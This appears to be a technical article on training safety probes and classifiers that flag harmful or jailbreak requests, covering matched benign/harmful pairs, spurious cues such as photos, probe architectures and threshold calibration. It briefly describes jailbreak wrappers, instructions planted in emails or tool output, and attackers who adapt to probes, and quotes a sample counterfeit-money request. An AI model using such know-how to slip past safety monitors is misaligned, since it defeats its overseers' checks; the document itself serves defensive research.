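A matched pair holds every cue fixed at once, including those the developer hasn't thought of, provided that both members really share them. The reason is that each example pushes a probe's weights along its hidden state by its label minus its score. Suppose both members of a pair have the same photo, which adds d to their hidden states. If the harmful one scores p₁ and the benign one p₀, their combined push along d is

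(1 − p₁) + (0 − p₀) = 1 − p₁ − p₀

If a harmful and a harmless training example both contain a photo, their effects on how the classifier treats photos can cancel. At the start, both score 0.5, so they push equally in opposite directions. The pushes still cancel when the harmful example scores 0.9 and the harmless one 0.1. If only the harmful example had a photo, nothing would offset its initial push of 0.5 towards treating photos as a sign of harm.

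Hateful Memes, a dataset that Facebook released in 2020, popularized this idea for images with text. It includes benign confounders, which are copies of hateful memes with either the picture or the caption replaced so that the result is no longer hateful. When a meme has a confounder of each kind, its picture and its caption each appear in both a hateful and a harmless example, so a detector can't determine the label from either one alone and has to combine them.

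Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, give a recipe for making such pairs from text in large numbers:

1. Take a harmful request from one of 31 public datasets and have Claude rewrite it as a real person would type it.
2. Have Claude write a harmless twin that keeps as many of the words as possible. One request asks which printer makes passable "twenty pound notes", and its twin asks about "stage money notes".
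3. Track words that keep turning up on one side only, and have later pairs use them on the other side.
4. For jailbreaks, put both members inside the same one of 261 wrappers, such as a role-play persona. For planted instructions, hide both in the same email, web page or tool output.
5. End both members of these wrapped pairs with the same refusal from the assistant.

Step 3 prevents a detector from using trigger words, and steps 4 and 5 prevent it from using the wrapper or the refusal. The recipe doesn't cover images, but a developer could extend it by attaching the same harmless picture to both members of some pairs and leaving the other pairs without one.

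Matched pairs make the task much harder, and Wu and Wei measured by how much. On several public datasets, probes on a 7-billion-parameter model were close to a perfect AUROC after just 32 labels, because the words gave the label away. For the new pairs, Wu and Wei fitted a formula for the probe's error, defined as 1 minus AUROC. Here N is the model's size in billions of parameters, D is the number of labels, and E(N) is the lowest error that a model of that size can reach:

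error = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

For pairs of true and false statements and the Qwen2.5 models, E(N) is 0.15 × N^(−0.22) and B is 3,400. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts an error of about 0.32 (an AUROC of 0.68) with 1,000 labels and an AUROC of about 0.90 with 100,000. The formula's predictions differ from the measured errors by 0.03 on average, and the constants differ for other tasks and models. Still, developers used to benchmarks that saturate at 32 labels should plan to collect far more.

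Wu and Wei trained and tested their probes on pairs constructed by the same method. Their results therefore show how well probes learn from matched pairs, but not whether those probes flag fewer ordinary requests than probes trained the usual way.

Another kind of pair combines the same picture with a harmful question and a benign one, as VLGuard does for its safe images. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 700 photos with two questions each, one benign and one harmful only in combination with the photo. The fine-tuned model wrongly refused 7.0% of VLGuard's benign requests, compared with 41% to 42% for a far larger training pipeline. The gap is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the pairs contributed, because the two approaches differ in much more than pairing. The results also measure a model's refusals rather than a detector's flags.

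Paired examples fail when the edit that makes a request benign also adds a cue the detector can learn. To make benign controls, *Multi2AV-Safety* removes the harmful parts of requests that combine three or four types of input, such as text, images and audio, which leaves controls with two or three types. These controls are reasonable test inputs, but a detector trained on them and the originals could learn to count input types. Deleting the picture from every harmful request to get a benign one would recreate the holiday-photo problem, because only the harmful request in each pair would have a picture.

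A developer also has to keep both members of a pair together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the probe is tested on scenes it was trained on, and its score partly reflects memorization. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazards on construction sites, keeps pairs together this way for 355 pairs of images.

Even good pairs don't guarantee that a detector will transfer. Saha and colleagues found that training detectors on labels improved them considerably on familiar kinds of harm from images and captions, but much less on unfamiliar kinds. Vision-language models also responded only weakly when an edit to the picture or caption changed the correct label. A pair rules out the features its two examples share, but the detector can still learn a remaining difference that isn't the harmful one.

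### Better data or a better probe?

Google DeepMind's study of probes for Gemini is relevant to whether developers could fix the detector instead of the data. Kramár and colleagues wanted to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, including long prompts where only a small part is harmful. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Training on long prompts helped, but it cost more than ten times as much as changing the probe, for similar results.

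A change to the architecture solved most of this problem. The simplest probes average the scores of all tokens. If 20 tokens in a prompt of 10,000 score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.99, and the probe misses the attack. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe takes the highest token score for each of several learned directions and adds up those scores, so harmless text can't dilute the harmful part.

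Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization takes both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. Their training set had attacks in single prompts and in longer conversations, along with "hard negatives", benign prompts that resemble attacks. Hard negatives matter because harmful requests about hacking resemble the everyday work of computer security professionals. They also tested on long prompts, known jailbreaks and automated attacks, none of which appeared in training. Jailbreaks and long conversations remained difficult, and their methods did little against attackers who adapt to the probe.

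The probe's architecture probably matters less for a spurious cue than it did for prompt length. In a long prompt, averaging dilutes a signal that the probe has learned to recognize, and taking the maximum recovers it, but with an image cue the probe has learned the wrong signal. If every harmful training prompt had an image, some image tokens would get high scores, and a probe that takes the maximum would keep those scores undiluted. It could well flag more holiday photos than an averaging probe would. Kramár and colleagues didn't test this because they studied cyberattacks, not images.

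### What balancing leaves behind

A developer can only balance features that somebody has listed. Image presence and answer format, combined with the harmful or harmless label, make eight groups to fill. Each further yes-or-no feature doubles that number, so ten features make 2,048 groups. At 100 examples per group, the training set would need 204,800 carefully chosen examples, which nobody is likely to assemble by hand.

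VLGuard controls the images well but not the wording of the questions. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and Chen and colleagues found that their opening words helped predict the label.

GuardReasoner-VL probably has a similar gap. Some of its text comes from WildGuard's training data, where refusals are linked to safety, and balancing text against images doesn't break that link. Feng and colleagues found a weakness in the earlier, text-only GuardReasoner models that GuardReasoner-VL may well share, but they didn't test it. Their repair for text guards also requires someone to notice the cue first.

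Removing one cue can make another more important, because training still favors any cue that reduces the detector's errors. For example, Li and colleagues' refusal neurons tracked the dataset once image presence was constant. After rebalancing, a developer should therefore repeat the crossed tests and hold out whole sources again, instead of checking only the cue that caused the complaint.

Rebalancing may also lower the score on the original benchmark, as it does in the worked example, because using the cue raises a detector's score on a test set that shares it. The size of the drop depends on how much other evidence the detector can use. Kale and Vishwanath's probes caught slightly more attacks after losing their cue, so a large drop suggests that the detector had learned little about harm.

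Part of a drop in performance after a change of training set may be due only to the threshold. A detector trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign examples has a 50% prior for harm. If one request in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic, the detector's log-odds are too high by ln(999), or about 6.9, and an input that it scores at 0.5 has only a 0.1% chance of being harmful. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* advises anyone deploying a probe to recalibrate it and measure false positives on their own data. After a change of training set, that means choosing a new threshold before comparing the old and new detectors, and comparing them at the same false positive rate on photos as well as on text.
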